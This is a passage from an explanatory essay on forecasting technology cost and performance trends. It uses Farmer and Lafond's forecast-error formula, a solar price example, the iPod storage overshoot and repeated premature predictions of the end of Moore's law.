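$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

Here $y_t$ is the natural logarithm of the cost in year $t$, $\mu$ is the average yearly change in $y_t$, and $n_t$ is a random shock with standard deviation $K$. If a shortage raises the cost one year, the next year's change starts from that higher cost. Costs therefore don't automatically return to the old trend line, and the shocks add up.

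To make a forecast, Farmer and Lafond start from the latest cost and apply the average yearly change over the past $m$ years. If the shocks are independent, the expected squared error after $\tau$ years, measured in logarithms, is

$$K^2\,\frac{m-1}{m-3}\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

The $\tau$ in the brackets comes from future shocks. The $\tau^2/m$ comes from error in the estimated trend, which adds the same mistake to the forecast every year. The two terms are equal when the forecast extends as far ahead as the record goes back. Beyond that point, the trend error matters more, and the typical forecast error grows almost in proportion to the number of years ahead instead of its square root. The fraction $(m-1)/(m-3)$ corrects for having to estimate $K$, and matters mainly when the record is short.

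Farmer and Lafond then made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years from points in the past, each based on only six years of costs. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as it predicts. This is probably because shocks aren't independent, so an unusually good year tends to be followed by another. Farmer and Lafond added a correction for this and chose its size to match the errors. The corrected formula therefore fits partly because it was adjusted to fit, though a single value worked for all 20 forecast lengths.

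The tests included technologies whose trends changed abruptly, so the estimated errors allow for some changes like these. But Farmer and Lafond excluded technologies without a clear record of improvement, which probably makes trends look more reliable than they are. Costs also fell slightly more slowly than forecast over the longest periods.

Their forecast for solar panels shows how to calculate a range. Over 33 years, the logarithm of the price fell by an average of 0.10 a year, with $K = 0.15$. Panels cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, so the central forecast for 2030, in 2013 dollars, is

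$$0.82 \times \exp(-0.10 \times 17) \approx \$0.15$$

With $\tau = 17$ and $m = 33$, the expression in brackets is about 26, and the correction for related shocks raises it to about 47. The standard deviation of the forecast is $0.15 \times \sqrt{47}$, or about 1.03 in logarithms. A 95% range extends 1.96 standard deviations either way, which means dividing and multiplying the central forecast by about 7.6, to get 2 cents and $1.13.

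The direction of change is more certain than its size. Farmer and Lafond estimated about a 5% chance that solar panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. By the same method, the chance for 2018 was about 14%, because the trend had less time to outweigh the shocks.

A longer record helps most with long forecasts. The table shows roughly how far off a typical forecast would be, using the solar figures for the yearly trend and shocks.

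| Years ahead | Expected fall in price | Typical error, 10-year record | Typical error, 40-year record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6-fold | 1.8-fold | 1.6-fold |
| 10 | 2.7-fold | 2.7-fold | 2.1-fold |
| 20 | 7.4-fold | 5.8-fold | 3.1-fold |

With only ten years of data, the typical error in a ten-year forecast is as large as the expected improvement. Technologies that improve faster also tend to have larger shocks. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the shock size $K$ is about 0.02 plus three-quarters of the yearly improvement rate.

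This method would not have corrected the iPod forecast. In Farmer and Lafond's 20-year record for hard disks, cost fell by an average of 44% a year and $K$ was 0.32. Applying those figures to the 160-gigabyte iPod of 2007 gives a central forecast for 2015 of about 17,000 gigabytes, with a 95% range of roughly 1,000 to 280,000. The actual figure was 128. The range accounts for uncertainty about the cost of storage, but not about whether customers would want more of it in a music player.

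### Why forecasts of the end often fail too

People have also predicted the end of exponential trends much too early, especially the end of Moore's law. Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, studied one of these mistakes. Chip makers use light to print circuit patterns on silicon, a process called optical lithography. The smallest detail they can print is

$$\frac{k\lambda}{A}$$

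where $\lambda$ is the wavelength of the light, $A$ is the lens's numerical aperture (a measure of its size), and $k$ depends on factors such as the light-sensitive coating on the silicon.

In 1977, experts thought that $k$ was about 1, that $A$ could not exceed about 0.167, and that wavelengths below about 0.24 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) would be impractical. This put the limit at 0.24/0.167, or about 1.44 micrometres. By 1994 the predicted limit had fallen to about 0.2 micrometres.

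The formula was right, but the experts had treated the performance of their time as a permanent limit. Lens makers produced much larger lenses, and better coatings reduced $k$. Chip makers also learned to focus within a smaller margin of error, which made the larger lenses usable. Meanwhile, IBM alone had spent more than a billion dollars on X-ray lithography, one of the expected replacements.

Moore made a similar mistake in 1995. He saw no way for conventional optics to get below 0.18 micrometres, though he admitted that "some of us" had said the same about one micrometre. By 2007 Intel had reached 0.045 micrometres, still using light and lenses.

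Moore's inside knowledge had misled him before. In 1975 he calculated that the number of components on a chip, which had been doubling every year, should start doubling every two years. But he delayed the change by five years in his forecast because he knew Intel was developing larger memory chips. These chips turned out to be prone to errors and never went on sale as memory, and growth slowed immediately. In his 1995 talk, Moore said he would have done better to trust the calculation.

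People kept predicting the end of Moore's law. Brooks's 2008 slides report that Moore worried it had only ten years left. The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore* quotes the Intel engineer Mark Bohr as saying "The end of Moore's Law is always 10 years away". In Chip History's *When the death of Moore's Law was greatly exaggerated*, the chip analyst G. Dan Hutcheson gives his own record on the subject as 38 to 0.

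This is good evidence against trusting every warning, but weaker evidence that the trend will continue. Someone who predicts each year that a trend will last another year will be right every time except the last. Moore's law has also lasted unusually long, so we can't judge from its history how often such warnings are wrong in general.

How well Moore's law has held up also depends on its definition, since clock speed stalled while transistor counts kept rising. IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* notes that the law's meaning has changed repeatedly. According to Wikipedia's *Moore's law*, the head of Nvidia considered the law dead in 2022, while the head of Intel disagreed.

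### Checks before extending a trend

How far a trend can be trusted depends partly on the length of the forecast compared with the length of the record. Brooks had about four years of iPod data and extended the trend 27 years, to 2034. Under Farmer and Lafond's formula, such a forecast is fragile even if demand continues, because any error in the estimated growth rate affects every year of it.

One way to test a trend is to hide the last few readings and see whether the earlier ones predict them. This can expose a bad trend, but a trend that passes may still end. Extrapolating the iPod's capacity from 2002 to 2005 gives 172 gigabytes for September 2007, only 7% above the actual 160, yet the trend ended a year later.

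Agreement between Moore's law and Wright's law is also weak evidence that a forecast is right. Lafond and colleagues found that the two laws' forecasts usually miss in the same direction and by similar amounts, so neither is an independent check on the other.

Another way to test a forecast is to restate it in familiar terms and ask who would want the result or pay for it. Few people need 83 years of music in their pocket, and chip sales can't make up the whole world economy. A trend can also become harder to sustain while the performance curve still looks smooth, and records of spending, research staff and sales can reveal this.

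When someone claims that a physical limit is near, it helps to know which parts of the calculation engineers can change. They can't make sound travel much faster through air, but in lithography they could improve the lens, the coating and the light source. They may also get around a limit on one component, as robot builders did by using several sonar sensors at once.

Finally, how far a forecast can be wrong depends on how many doublings it assumes, as well as how many years it covers. If a measure stays at today's level, a forecast of one doubling will be twice the actual value, while a forecast of five doublings will be 32 times the actual value. Battery energy per kilogram doubles about every ten years, so a ten-year forecast assumes only one doubling. The length of software tasks that AI systems can complete has recently doubled every 3.6 months. Extending that trend for ten years assumes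 about 33 more doublings, which would turn a task of one working week into one of about 200 million years.
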